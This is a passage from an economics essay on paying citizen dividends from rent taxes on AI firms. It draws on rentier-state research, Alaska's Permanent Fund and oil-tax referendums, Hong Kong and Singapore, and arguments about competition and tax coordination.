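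Hall also expects public demands to go far beyond what the companies have offered, and the Sanders bill supports this prediction. When he wrote in May, he could find no state or federal bill that proposed populist measures on the scale of the job losses AI executives were predicting. A month later, Sanders asked for half of each company, compared with the 5% OpenAI reportedly had in mind.

Hall advises AI companies to concentrate on measuring job losses and leave the settlement to the people affected. He also suggests commitments that take effect automatically, such as profit-sharing that begins when unemployment reaches a set level. He speculates that a serious backlash would require both a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points and a widespread belief that AI was responsible.

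The commitment problem makes it difficult to time negotiations. If job losses are what lead people to negotiate, some of them will already have lost the ability to strike. An automatic commitment has the same weakness, because it takes effect just as workers lose the power to enforce it. Votes could make up for that lost power, and public anger might peak then, but the owners would know that the threat of a strike was fading.

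A company could reduce this problem by handing over something of value now. When OpenAI removed its profit cap, its nonprofit received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. A public fund could hold similar warrants in every large AI company, with profits or unemployment as the trigger. The companies would give up little unless AI transformed the economy, and the public would already own the claim if it did. The companies could still refuse to honor the warrants, but they would be breaking the same body of law that protects their shareholders.

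## What oil states and Alaska show about living on rent

Suppose the state overcomes all these obstacles and a few AI firms pay it a large rent every year. The governments of oil-exporting countries have lived on similar income for decades, and political scientists have studied how it changes those governments. Alaska also pays part of its oil wealth to residents in equal shares, so it is the closest thing to a trial of the citizen dividend.

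### Why an oil government asks little of its citizens

In 1970, the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy called Iran a rentier state because its government regularly received large payments from foreign oil companies. Few Iranians worked in the oil industry, so the government could keep increasing its spending without taxing the population or making the rest of the economy more productive.

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani expanded this idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). A government that lives on oil doesn't have to build a tax administration and, as in Levi's theory, has less reason to give citizens a say. Luciani added that citizens behave differently too, because someone who wants more of the oil money can usually get it faster by courting an official than by joining others to demand a different government.

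An equal dividend would remove the reason to seek favor from officials, since nobody could get a larger share. But the government would still not need its citizens' money. A state that collected all its revenue from three AI firms would have to know a great deal about those firms, but little more about its citizens than their names and bank details.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory with data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997. Countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, had lower democracy scores five years later, after allowing for income, religion and earlier scores. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale than it otherwise would have. Ross found some evidence that light taxes and generous spending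 played a part, as the theory predicts, but oil governments also spent more on their armed forces.

A comparison like this can mislead, because a dictator who frightens off every other business will end up with an economy that depends on oil, even if oil did nothing to make him a dictator. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and compared countries with themselves over time. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource income went with less democracy in eight of them and with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical tests, on up to 163 countries, also found no long-run tendency toward autocracy.

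In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the tests on the same data and reached a different conclusion. Countries with oil became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without it became much more so, and a study of each oil country's own history misses that difference. The long time span also hid a change in who received the money, because foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalized oil or changed the terms in the 1970s. One estimate puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

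From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's tests, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They also acknowledge that they can't prove that government control of the money caused the change. Of the eleven countries that already produced significant amounts of oil in 1960, six are on the Persian Gulf, so something else about that region may explain part of the gap. (The tests do allow for democracy spreading between neighbors.)

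Even so, their account fits the timing better than the claim that oil never mattered. Oil did little visible harm to democracy until governments learned to collect the rent that companies had been keeping, which is worrying for a dividend state.

A country that is already democratic may be safer. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, while Andersen and Ross cite research that finds no average effect on democracies. A democracy that began to live on AI rent might therefore keep its elections. But few democracies have drawn most of their revenue from oil, so nobody can be very confident of this.

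### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the theory to AI. They argue that governments look after people because people produce taxable income and because they can threaten a government's hold on power through votes or revolt. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. The government would gain no revenue from funding a school, for example, because the graduates would never earn a taxable wage.

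They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to build other industries, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and clerks. AI doesn't run out, and it could do those jobs. They suggest watching where public revenue comes from as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while by their figures oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

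Countries with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

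Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones, so they think only democracies are likely to escape the curse. Norway escaped it, but it was a stable democracy with capable officials long before it found oil. Their argument is weakest for countries like Norway, because a government that can be voted out still has the second of their reasons to look after people, even if it has lost the first.

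An oil state usually owns the oil in the ground, so it can hire a company to pump it, replace that company or do the work itself. The comparison with AI fails here because AI firms own their models and the income from them. Drago and Laine call the firms "the new rentiers" and expect states to tax them more as they grow, which assumes that the states will be able to collect.

A ruler who owns oil can pay his police from the proceeds and ignore nearly everyone else. Bates and Lien's argument predicts that a ruler who lives on taxes from three AI firms would have to consult them. Citizens would still be left out, but the ruler would find it harder to turn the money into personal power. If the state owned half of every AI company, as in the Sanders bill, it would have a safer claim to the money but would also be much more like an oil state.

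Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, so they can prosper while their own people are poor. An AI firm that sold mainly to domestic households would need those households to have money, so it would have some reason to support a dividend. Drago and Laine reply that firms and governments could eventually trade mostly with each other.

### How revenue comes to depend on capital

The shift toward capital begins long before AI does all the work. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) calculate how automation would affect European Union budgets at today's tax rates, which average 37% on labor and just under 20% on capital.

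In the model, machines already do 54% of the tasks in the private sector and 22% in public services such as health and education. The main scenario raises these shares by 5 and 2.5 percentage points. The economy grows by about 12% and capital income by 23%, but wages rise by only 2.8%.

On these figures, workers earn about €52 of every €100 of income before the change and pay €19.20 in tax, while owners of capital earn €48 and pay €9.40. Afterwards, workers pay about €19.70 and owners pay €11.60. Capital's share of this revenue rises from 33% to 37%, and about four fifths of the extra money comes from capital.

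Revenue therefore grows more slowly than the economy. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit widens by 0.87% of output. If governments keep the quantity of services constant, the budget improves by 1.54% of output. A minimal state would buy few of these services, so rising demand for them would strain its budget less.

Depending on capital income in this model is very different from depending on a handful of firms. Capital income here includes the profits of small shops and the income of self-employed plumbers, and the main version of the model has no monopoly profit. Bastani and colleagues also present their scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

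They do calculate how AI rent would change the budget. The budget gains only if the state taxes this rent more heavily than ordinary capital income. If rent replaced ordinary capital income worth 5% of output, a state that captured 49% of the rent, the highest rate in the bargaining model, would gain about 1.5% of output. A state that faced both hiding and weak enforcement would capture 13.6% of the rent and lose 0.3% of output.

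The owners' location matters even more. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit widens by 2.9% of output, compared with 0.8% or less if they pay tax where the machines operate. For a country that imports its AI, the right to tax income at its source is worth at least 2% of output a year in this scenario.

### Paying out oil money before the government spends it

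Some economists think the cure for the resource curse is to give the resource revenue directly to citizens. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed this in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003), using Nigeria as their example. Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, yet income per person was no higher in 2000 than in 1970. The share of people living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36% to nearly 70%.

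Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian compared countries and found that oil and minerals slowed growth mainly by weakening institutions such as courts and honest administration. They therefore wanted Nigeria to pay its oil revenue to citizens in equal amounts. If the government then needed money for roads or soldiers, it would have to tax people and justify the spending. They expected some corruption in the payments too, but thought almost anything would be better than the existing system.

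Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, turned this into a general plan called "oil to cash" in 2011. A government would regularly pay some or all of its resource revenue to every citizen, then tax part of it back as ordinary income. If oil brings in $1,000 per citizen, and the government pays it all out and taxes it at 20%, the government ends up with $200 per citizen. But every citizen knows how large the oil revenue is and has seen the government take a fifth of it.

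The plan is politically difficult because the rulers who would have to adopt it often benefit from the present arrangement. Nigeria never adopted it. The payments may also be small. Spread over 35 years and roughly 100 million people, Nigeria's $350 billion comes to about $100 a person each year, which would have mattered to someone living on a dollar a day but would not have replaced a wage.

Iran came closer in December 2010, when the government raised energy prices sharply and began paying nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. It left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and inflation destroyed most of its value. The payments did not give Iranians much control over their government.

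A minimal state that taxes only rent could pay the dividend Moss proposes, but it couldn't tax the dividend back as income. Its citizens would receive money from the state every year without ever paying it any. By Moss's reasoning, they would then watch less closely how much rent the state collected and what it did with the rent it didn't pay out.

### How Alaska built its fund

Alaska owns the land under Prudhoe Bay, the largest oil field in North America, so it collects royalties as well as taxes. In 1969 it sold drilling rights there for $900 million, and the legislature spent most of the money within a few years. Many Alaskans thought the state had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which must receive at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar lease income. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not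 its principal.

In 1980 Alaska passed a dividend law and abolished its personal income tax. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, the law would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so the residents who had been there longest would have received about twenty times as much as someone who had just arrived. The US Supreme Court struck this down as unconstitutional in 1982. The legislature replaced it with equal payments to everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months, and the first checks, for $1,000, went out that June.

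For the next three decades, the payment followed a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

### Two votes on the oil tax

Of the 12,086 corporations that filed Alaska tax returns in 2013, only 18 were oil and gas companies, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Oil Tax Cuts Veto Referendum, Ballot Measure 1 (August 2014)*. Yet oil supplied about 90% of the money that the legislature was free to allocate.

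In 2006 Alaska changed its main oil tax to a 22.5% tax on profits. That summer, FBI agents searched the offices of several legislators, and the following May the head of VECO, an oil-services company, pleaded guilty to bribing legislators during the debate over the tax. Governor Sarah Palin then persuaded the legislature to pass a higher tax, known as Alaska's Clear and Equitable Share, in November 2007. The rate was 25% on profits of up to $30 a barrel and rose by 0.4 percentage points for each dollar of profit above that. Oil prices rose sharply the next year, and the state added a one-time rebate of $1,200 to the dividend.

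In 2013 Governor Sean Parnell replaced the 2007 tax with a flat 35% tax and a credit for each barrel. On a barrel that earned a $70 profit, the 2007 tax took 41%, or $28.70. The new tax took $19.50 after a $5 credit. The bill passed the Senate by 11 votes to 9. It would have failed without the votes of two senators who, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), also worked for ConocoPhillips, one of the state's three main oil producers.

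Opponents collected enough signatures to force an August 2014 referendum on repealing the cut. Six years later, supporters of a higher tax tried again with a new tax on the three largest oil fields. The figures for that vote come from Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Measure 1, North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)*.

| | August 2014 | November 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Votes for the higher tax | 89,608 (47.3%) | 145,392 (42.1%) |
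| Votes for the lower tax | 99,855 (52.7%) | 199,667 (57.9%) |
| Money raised for the higher tax | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Money raised against it | $14.2 million | $20.9 million |
| Last dividend before the vote | $900 | $992 |

Both sides appealed to the dividend. In 2014, supporters of the tax cut pointed out that Alaska's oil output had fallen by nearly 31% since 2007 while output in Texas had risen by 70%. Their opponents replied that Alaska's output had been falling since 1988, and called it a myth that dividends depended on tax breaks. In 2020, the campaign for the higher tax told Alaskans that the cut had cost them part of their dividends. Three legislators who opposed the higher tax argued that it would stop investment and that anyone who wanted full dividends had to vote no.

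The oil companies' money probably mattered, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In 2014 the industry's side raised 29 times as much as its opponents and won so narrowly that the result would have flipped if about 5,100 voters had switched sides. In 2020 it raised less than 13 times as much and won easily. The second vote came during the pandemic and after a collapse in oil prices, when voters had more reason to worry about jobs. The industry's side said that oil supported a quarter of the state's jobs and wages.

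Kevin Banks, a former director of Alaska's oil and gas division, worried in 2014 that future candidates for office would remember how much the oil companies had spent and avoid opposing them.

In 2020, supporters of the higher tax estimated that it would raise about $1 billion a year. Split among dividend recipients, that would have been almost $1,600 each, more than that year's dividend. The campaign against the tax raised $20.9 million, about what the tax would have cost the companies in eight days.

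The proposal did not promise to add the revenue to the dividend, though, and neither law had linked the two. The fund receives royalties, not production taxes, and the dividend formula depended on the fund's investment performance over five years. Alaskans who voted for the lower tax in 2014 therefore did not risk any of their next dividend, and the cost appeared later in the state budget.

### The dividend after 2016

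Oil prices fell by more than half after the summer of 2014 and left Alaska with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The payment fell from $2,072 to $1,022, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former senators. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money every year, regardless of the formula, and that the governor could veto it.

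Many Alaskans were angry. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in October 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and return what the state had withheld, but he could not get the legislature to agree.

A 2018 law also lets the state spend about 5% of the fund's value each year on the budget. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the $83 billion fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, while oil provides only about a third of the state's revenue. Alaska has largely moved from living on oil to living on investments, but the dividend now competes with schools and hospitals for the same money.

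For 2025, Dunleavy proposed a dividend of roughly $3,900. It would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state's education and health departments combined. The legislature set it at $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) describes as the smallest in the state's history when adjusted for inflation. In 2026 residents received $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

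Politicians still pay attention to the people who receive the dividend. Brooks notes that lawmakers have approved larger payments in election years since 2020. From 2021 to 2026, the payment averaged about $2,060 in election years and $1,140 in other years, although high oil prices partly explain the unusually large 2022 payment.

Alaskans have therefore defended the dividend, with only partial success since 2016, but not the oil tax. After the state halved the dividend because it lacked oil money, support for a higher oil tax was lower than before. Some politicians defended both. Wielechowski, who had sued over the dividend, said he would not consider an income or sales tax until the state had fixed its oil tax. He also campaigned for the higher oil tax proposed in 2020, but most voters rejected it.

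A dividend state could make the connection clearer by paying out each year's rent tax directly. But payments would then rise and fall with the firms' profits, which Alaska's five-year average was meant to prevent. People with no other income could not easily live on a payment that halved in a bad year.

Two other differences favor the minimal state. It would have no public schools or hospitals to fund alongside the dividend, although citizens would have to buy those services out of their payments. Alaskans also had wages to protect when the oil companies warned about jobs. In an economy where AI did most of the work, few people would earn wages from the firms, so that warning would be less persuasive.

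### The government above Alaska

Alaska could collect from companies much richer than itself partly because it belongs to a much more powerful country. Federal agents and prosecutors, not state police, investigated the bribes over the 2006 oil tax. (They made serious mistakes. Courts threw out the convictions of two legislators because prosecutors had withheld evidence, and both men later pleaded guilty to reduced charges.)

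Federal regulators also helped protect the tax base. The main producers owned most of the pipeline that carried their oil south, and Alaska taxed the oil's value after subtracting the cost of transport. A high pipeline charge therefore shielded profit from the tax, much as a false transfer price would. State and federal regulators both had authority over pipeline charges and found that the owners had charged too much.

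Alaska also relied heavily on its own lawyers and auditors to collect its oil revenue. In 1977 the state sued the producers for undervaluing the oil on which they paid royalties. The case took more than fifteen years and ended in settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

During that dispute, the oil companies objected that Alaskan judges and jurors couldn't be impartial, because money the state won might increase their dividends. State law now keeps the earnings on those settlements out of the dividend. The companies could also take their objection to federal court, where they could ask for a judge who didn't receive the payment. In a country where every citizen received a dividend from AI firms, every judge and juror would have a stake in tax cases against those firms. There would be no higher court to hear the firms' appeal or larger government to help the state collect.

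## How small the enforcing state could be

An independent minimal state would have to provide the prosecutors, regulators and courts that Alaska got from the federal government. The table lists what the program needs, with a real body for each to show the scale. Most of these bodies also do other work, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Function | What it is for | A real body, for scale | Does a minimal state already have it? |
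|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation and audit | Finding the rent and checking the firms' accounts | Norway's oil tax office: 51 staff in 2015 | In part: George's state assesses land |
| Courts | Settling tax disputes and ordering payment | US Tax Court: 19 seats for judges | Yes, but without tax specialists |
| Competition or licensing powers | Limiting how dominant one firm becomes | US Federal Trade Commission: about 1,300 staff and $425 million a year | No |
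| Treaties | Keeping profits from moving to untaxed places | Office of the US Trade Representative: more than 200 staff | In part: it has diplomats |
| Independent technical expertise | Testing AI models, including the auditors' own tools | Britain's AI Security Institute: began in 2023 with £100 million | No |
| Cyber and physical security | Protecting the tax office and backing its demands | US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: about $3 billion a year | Police and army yes, cyber defense in part |
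| Payment system | Paying every citizen exactly once | US Social Security: running costs of about 0.5% of benefits | No |

The new functions would cost about $6 billion a year. This covers the trade commission, the cybersecurity agency and a payment system as cheap to run as Social Security. It is 1.2% of the $490 billion the state collects in the bargaining model when the firm hides nothing. Adding the entire Internal Revenue Service, at about $12 billion, would bring the total to less than 4%.

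The military costs far more. The United States spends about $900 billion a year on defense, nearly twice what the model's state collects. The model also calculated dividends without subtracting the cost of the state. If a country this size kept its present military and taxed rent at 49%, firms would have to earn more than $1.8 trillion of rent a year before citizens received anything. A libertarian government might fight fewer wars and need a smaller military, but it would still have to be able to protect its data centers from other countries.

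A function's cost is also a poor measure of how far it departs from a minimal state. Licensing powers cost little, but they let officials decide who may do business. A technical institute needs few people, but it also needs a legal right to inspect private companies' models.

The state may also need a register of AI systems that own things. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that when a swarm of AI agents causes harm, nobody may know whose agents they were, and so who is liable. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property and make contracts, and the law would recognize only actions that carried its digital certificate. A tax office has a similar problem, because it can't send a bill until it knows who owns the income. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register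 voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

### Simpler taxes that need fewer officials

A state could do without some of these functions by accepting a cruder tax. It could tax AI chips or the electricity that data centers use, or presume that income is rent until a firm proves otherwise. It could also take shares once, as the Sanders bill would, and fund itself from the dividends. Each design would still require a payment system, cyber defense and police, but the other requirements differ.

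| Function | Levy on chips or power | Presumptive rent tax | One-time transfer of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation and audit | Meter readers and customs officers | Specialists to judge the firms' evidence | Auditors to catch profit moved to other companies |
| Courts | Few disputes, mostly about quantities | Many disputes about evidence | Shareholder lawsuits |
| Competition or licensing powers | Hardly any | Hardly any | Rules to stop companies with a common owner from colluding |
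| Treaties | Needed if data centers can move | Needed if profits can move | Less important for firms based at home |
| Technical expertise | Little | A great deal | Some |

A levy on electricity would need the smallest tax office, because utilities already meter their customers and a large data center is hard to hide. If a country's AI data centers drew 100 gigawatts all year, they would use 876 billion kilowatt-hours. To raise $490 billion, the state would have to charge 56 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than six times what American industry usually pays for power. A levy of 10 cents would raise $88 billion, about $258 a person.

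Like a token tax, the levy doesn't depend on how much rent a firm earns. At 56 cents per kilowatt-hour, a firm that used one gigawatt would owe $4.9 billion a year. A firm earning $10 billion of rent a year would pay and keep operating, but one earning $2 billion would close the data center or move it.

The tax base could also shrink. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If the chips and power needed fell just as fast, the levy on a model of the same ability would fall to an eighth in two years. Total tax revenue might still grow, because firms have so far spent such savings on training larger models.

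A chip levy has the advantage that very few companies make advanced chips. The country where they are made could charge buyers all over the world. Other countries could only tax imports, which firms could avoid by putting their chips somewhere else.

A transfer of shares needs no yearly estimate of rent, but the state takes part of the normal return and becomes an investor in the firms it polices. A presumptive tax comes closest to taxing only rent, but it needs the most expertise. A minimal state with few specialists could probably run only a modest power levy on its own, which would leave most of the rent with the firms.

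### Hong Kong and Singapore

Supporters of small government have long admired Hong Kong for its low taxes and reliable courts. Its government also owns nearly all the land and leases it to users, an arrangement George rejected because he feared favoritism. Hong Kong therefore seems a likely place for a government to fund itself from land rent while doing little else.

Land now pays for very little of it. In its revised estimate for 2025–26, the Hong Kong government put total revenue at HK$688.8 billion, of which land premiums, the sums developers pay for leases and for changes to them, made up HK$17.5 billion, or 2.5%. Profits tax brought in twelve times as much. (Hong Kong also charges a yearly rent on many leases, so the premium understates what it collects from land.)

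Land used to be a much larger source of revenue. Asia Times reports that premiums averaged HK$16.8 billion a year over the three years to March 2026, about HK$110 billion a year below the norm before China's property bubble burst in 2021. That is a fall of nearly 90%.

Collecting rent in advance makes revenue unstable. Suppose a site will earn HK$10 million of rent a year and investors want a 5% return. They would pay about HK$183 million for a fifty-year lease. If they wanted 7% instead, they would pay only about HK$138 million, although the rent hadn't changed. A state that sold AI firms long permits would have the same problem, whereas a yearly charge would follow the rent.

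George's worry about favoritism also applies. According to the Hong Kong government's *Capital Works Reserve Fund* estimates, public auctions and tenders brought in HK$8.4 billion in 2025–26, just under half of all premiums. Much of the rest typically comes from changes to existing leases, which developers negotiate with officials.

Hong Kong's government isn't minimal either. PwC puts public spending at 25.9% of GDP in 2026–27. The government plans to spend about 60% of its recurrent budget on areas such as health care, social welfare and education. Close to half the population lives in public or subsidized housing. Like Alaska, Hong Kong also has a larger government above it, since China handles its defense and foreign affairs.

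Singapore is independent and has its own army. Its government usually spends less than a fifth of GDP, but this makes it look closer to the ideal of a minimal state than it is. The state owns most of the land, and nearly four fifths of residents live in flats that its housing board built. Employers and most younger workers must together put 37% of wages, up to a ceiling, into a state-run savings scheme, and young men must do two years of national service. Temasek, a state-owned investment company, holds large stakes in the country's biggest businesses.

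Both governments collect taxes reliably at moderate rates, so a state can be strong without being expensive. But neither is narrow in scope, partly because a government that owns the land has to decide who may build on it and what they may build. George's version, in which private owners keep the land and pay most of its rent in tax, avoids some of these decisions, but no modern country relies on it for most of its revenue.

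### Strong enough to collect, strong enough to confiscate

A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, treats this as the basic political problem of a market economy. The problem is especially serious for a dividend state, which has to be stronger than the richest firms in the country and would therefore be stronger than any other property owner.

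Weingast found much of the answer in federalism, which he credits with protecting markets in England and the United States. When local governments make most economic policy and the central government can't overrule them, a town that takes too much loses its businesses to other towns. This remedy works badly for a rent tax, because the same freedom to leave that protects a firm from confiscation also stops the state in the bargaining model from taking more than 49%.

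The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan wanted constitutional limits instead. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), they assumed that a government will raise as much money as the rules allow. They thought citizens should prepare for such a government, though they didn't claim that every government behaves this way.

This assumption reverses the usual case for taxing rent, because a tax that people can't escape also lets a greedy government take the most. Suppose a tax on wages could raise at most $350 billion, because people would work less if the rate went any higher, while a tax on $1 trillion of pure rent could raise all of it. An honest government that needed $300 billion would do less harm by taxing rent, but a greedy one could take nearly three times as much from rent as from wages.

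An equal dividend weakens this objection, because citizens get the money back. The constitution could then limit how much the government keeps. If it could keep a tenth of the rent tax, collecting another $100 billion would add only $10 billion to its own budget. It would still have a reason to collect, but most of the gain would go to citizens. (Altman's proposed amendment would have limited the tax itself.)

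Someone still has to enforce the limit. Brennan and Buchanan mostly set this problem aside, observing that constitutions have often restrained governments. Buchanan had been more cautious in 1975, when he warned that democracy "may become its own Leviathan" unless a country both sets constitutional limits and enforces them (quoted in Online Library of Liberty, 2013). Courts are the obvious enforcers, but judges would receive the dividend too, and they depend on the government to carry out their rulings.

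Since 1991, Singapore's government has needed the president's consent to spend reserves built up by earlier governments. Ong Teng Cheong, the first president elected by voters, asked for an account of the reserves he was protecting. He later said officials had told him it would take 56 man-years to value the state's land and buildings. A guardian of an AI dividend would need its own auditors, or have to trust the government's figures.

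In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast argued that limits on government hold when citizens react together to a breach. A ruler who needs only one group's support can rob another group and share the proceeds with the first. Suppose the government seized the firm's $1 trillion of rent and gave half to the public. Each citizen would get about $1,470, slightly more than the $1,440 the 49% tax would have paid, so most would not protest for the firm's sake. The government could also cancel the dividend and let the firm keep half of the $490 billion tax in return for its support. To prevent both, citizens would have to defend the firm's property and the firm would have to defend the dividend.

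A simple rule would help voters act together, because everyone would notice a tax above 49% or an unequal payment, whereas few would notice a change to the definition of rent. A dividend state might therefore do better with a crude tax that voters understand than with an accurate one that only specialists can check.

Many rich democracies manage Weingast's dilemma fairly well. Denmark, for example, collects over 40% of GDP in tax and protects property well. But its government depends on millions of taxpayers, and Danish firms don't rival the state in power. If a state had only three taxpayers and could overpower them, much less would restrain it.

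### If competition removes the rent

This assumes that a few firms will keep earning a large rent, and economists disagree about whether they will. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib reply that such analyses came before cheap rival models and newer training methods.

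Their main argument is that a competitor can stay close to the leading developer for much less money, because large increases in computing power bring only modest gains in ability. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, although critics point out that this figure excludes its research costs.

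Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base gives a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this depends more on good problems than on users' conversations.

In early 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were estimated to be about six months behind the leading models. A leader can then charge a high price only for tasks that the free models can't yet do. But if it keeps releasing better models, there will always be some tasks that only its models can do, and its rent could last even though no single model stays ahead for long. A firm that restricts access to its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may also be harder to copy.

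Goldstein and Salib describe a possible economy in 2045 in which the world produces $672 trillion a year and four AI firms each earn $10 trillion of revenue. Competition holds their margins to 1%, so their combined profit is $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. A 49% tax on that profit would raise $196 billion. Even if one country of 340 million people collected all of it, each person would get about $576, in a world about six times richer than today's. Some or all of the $400 billion might be a normal return, in which case a rent tax would raise less, or nothing.

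Investors seem to expect much higher margins than in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, though they may be wrong. If OpenAI earned a 1% margin and investors paid 25 times its profit, it would need $5 trillion of revenue a year to justify its $1.25 trillion valuation.

Competition would lower prices for consumers, but someone with no wages would still need money to buy anything. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares competition and monopoly in an economy where people still work. Some workers compete with AI, some build it, and others use it without being replaced. A monopolist charges more for AI, which slows its spread, so fewer people lose their jobs to it but the economy produces less.

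In the same paper, when AI first spreads, a tax on monopoly profit raises too little to compensate the workers whose wages fall. The state also has to tax the workers who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later the profit grows enough to cover all the compensation. If AI firms compete, the money always has to come from the workers who build AI. A state that taxed only rent would therefore have too little money when the first workers lost income. It could treat the high pay of scarce engineers as a kind of rent, but many libertarians would object that this was a tax on wages under another name.

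Competition among AI developers could also move the rent to another part of the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib mention TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. George thought that the gains from progress eventually went to landowners. If AI made most things cheap except good locations and electricity, their owners might receive a larger share of income. The state could then tax rent that can't leave the country, which is close to what George proposed.

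The developers could remain powerful without earning much rent. Goldstein and Salib call the firms in their scenario immensely powerful, and a firm with $10 trillion in sales would be hard to shut down whatever its profit margin. But its customers could switch to one of the other three developers, so the state could enforce its laws more freely than it could against a single supplier.

### Breaking the firms up first

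If competition doesn't arise on its own, the state could create it, but only with some powers that a minimal state lacks. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that monopolies or small groups of firms already control parts of the AI supply chain. Goldstein and Salib summarize the remedies under discussion, which include regulating AI companies' prices, funding rivals and building a public alternative. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* adds limits on deals with suppliers and mandatory disclosure of training results. Its last resorts are a nationalized supply of computing power and a tax on monopoly.

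Libertarians would oppose most of this. The Cato Institute argues that the industry is more competitive than regulators think and that intervention could hurt the small companies it is supposed to help. Barnett (2026) also finds little basis for antitrust action at this stage. Goldstein and Salib are most critical of price regulation, because some monopoly profit gives firms a reason to innovate. They suggest that even if AI became a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now.

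Breakups are slow too. The US government sued AT&T, the telephone monopoly, in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. A breakup also weakens lobbying only if it produces many firms. If the state divided the bargaining model's firm into ten equal parts, each part would still gain more from the $100 million campaign than it cost, even if it paid for the campaign alone. Each firm's gain would fall below the cost only if there were more than a hundred firms.

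A minimal state could encourage competition by doing less. It could shorten patents, refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining rivals, or avoid requiring licenses that only large firms can afford. These steps need no new agency. They might not be enough against a firm whose advantage comes from its computing power, and fewer licenses would also mean fewer checks on dangerous models.

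### Several states in place of one strong one

Small states could also pool their bargaining power. A firm that can do without one market of five million people would find it much harder to leave twenty such markets at once.

Each member would be tempted to cheat. Suppose ten countries each have $100 billion of AI rent and agree to tax it at 49%, so each collects $49 billion. As in the bargaining model, 60% of the rent can move. If one country cuts its rate to 15% and attracts all of the other nine countries' movable rent, it will tax $640 billion and collect $96 billion, almost twice as much as before.

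The global minimum tax could prevent this without a central authority. If the other nine countries collect the difference between 15% and 49% from firms that move their profits, the firms gain nothing by moving. The country that cut its rate then collects 15% of its own $100 billion, or $15 billion, and would have been better off keeping its promise. The actual minimum is only 15%, far below the 49% in this example. Even so, the Hong Kong government, which has long attracted companies with low taxes, expects extra revenue from the international rules, according to its *Public Finance* summary for 2026–27.

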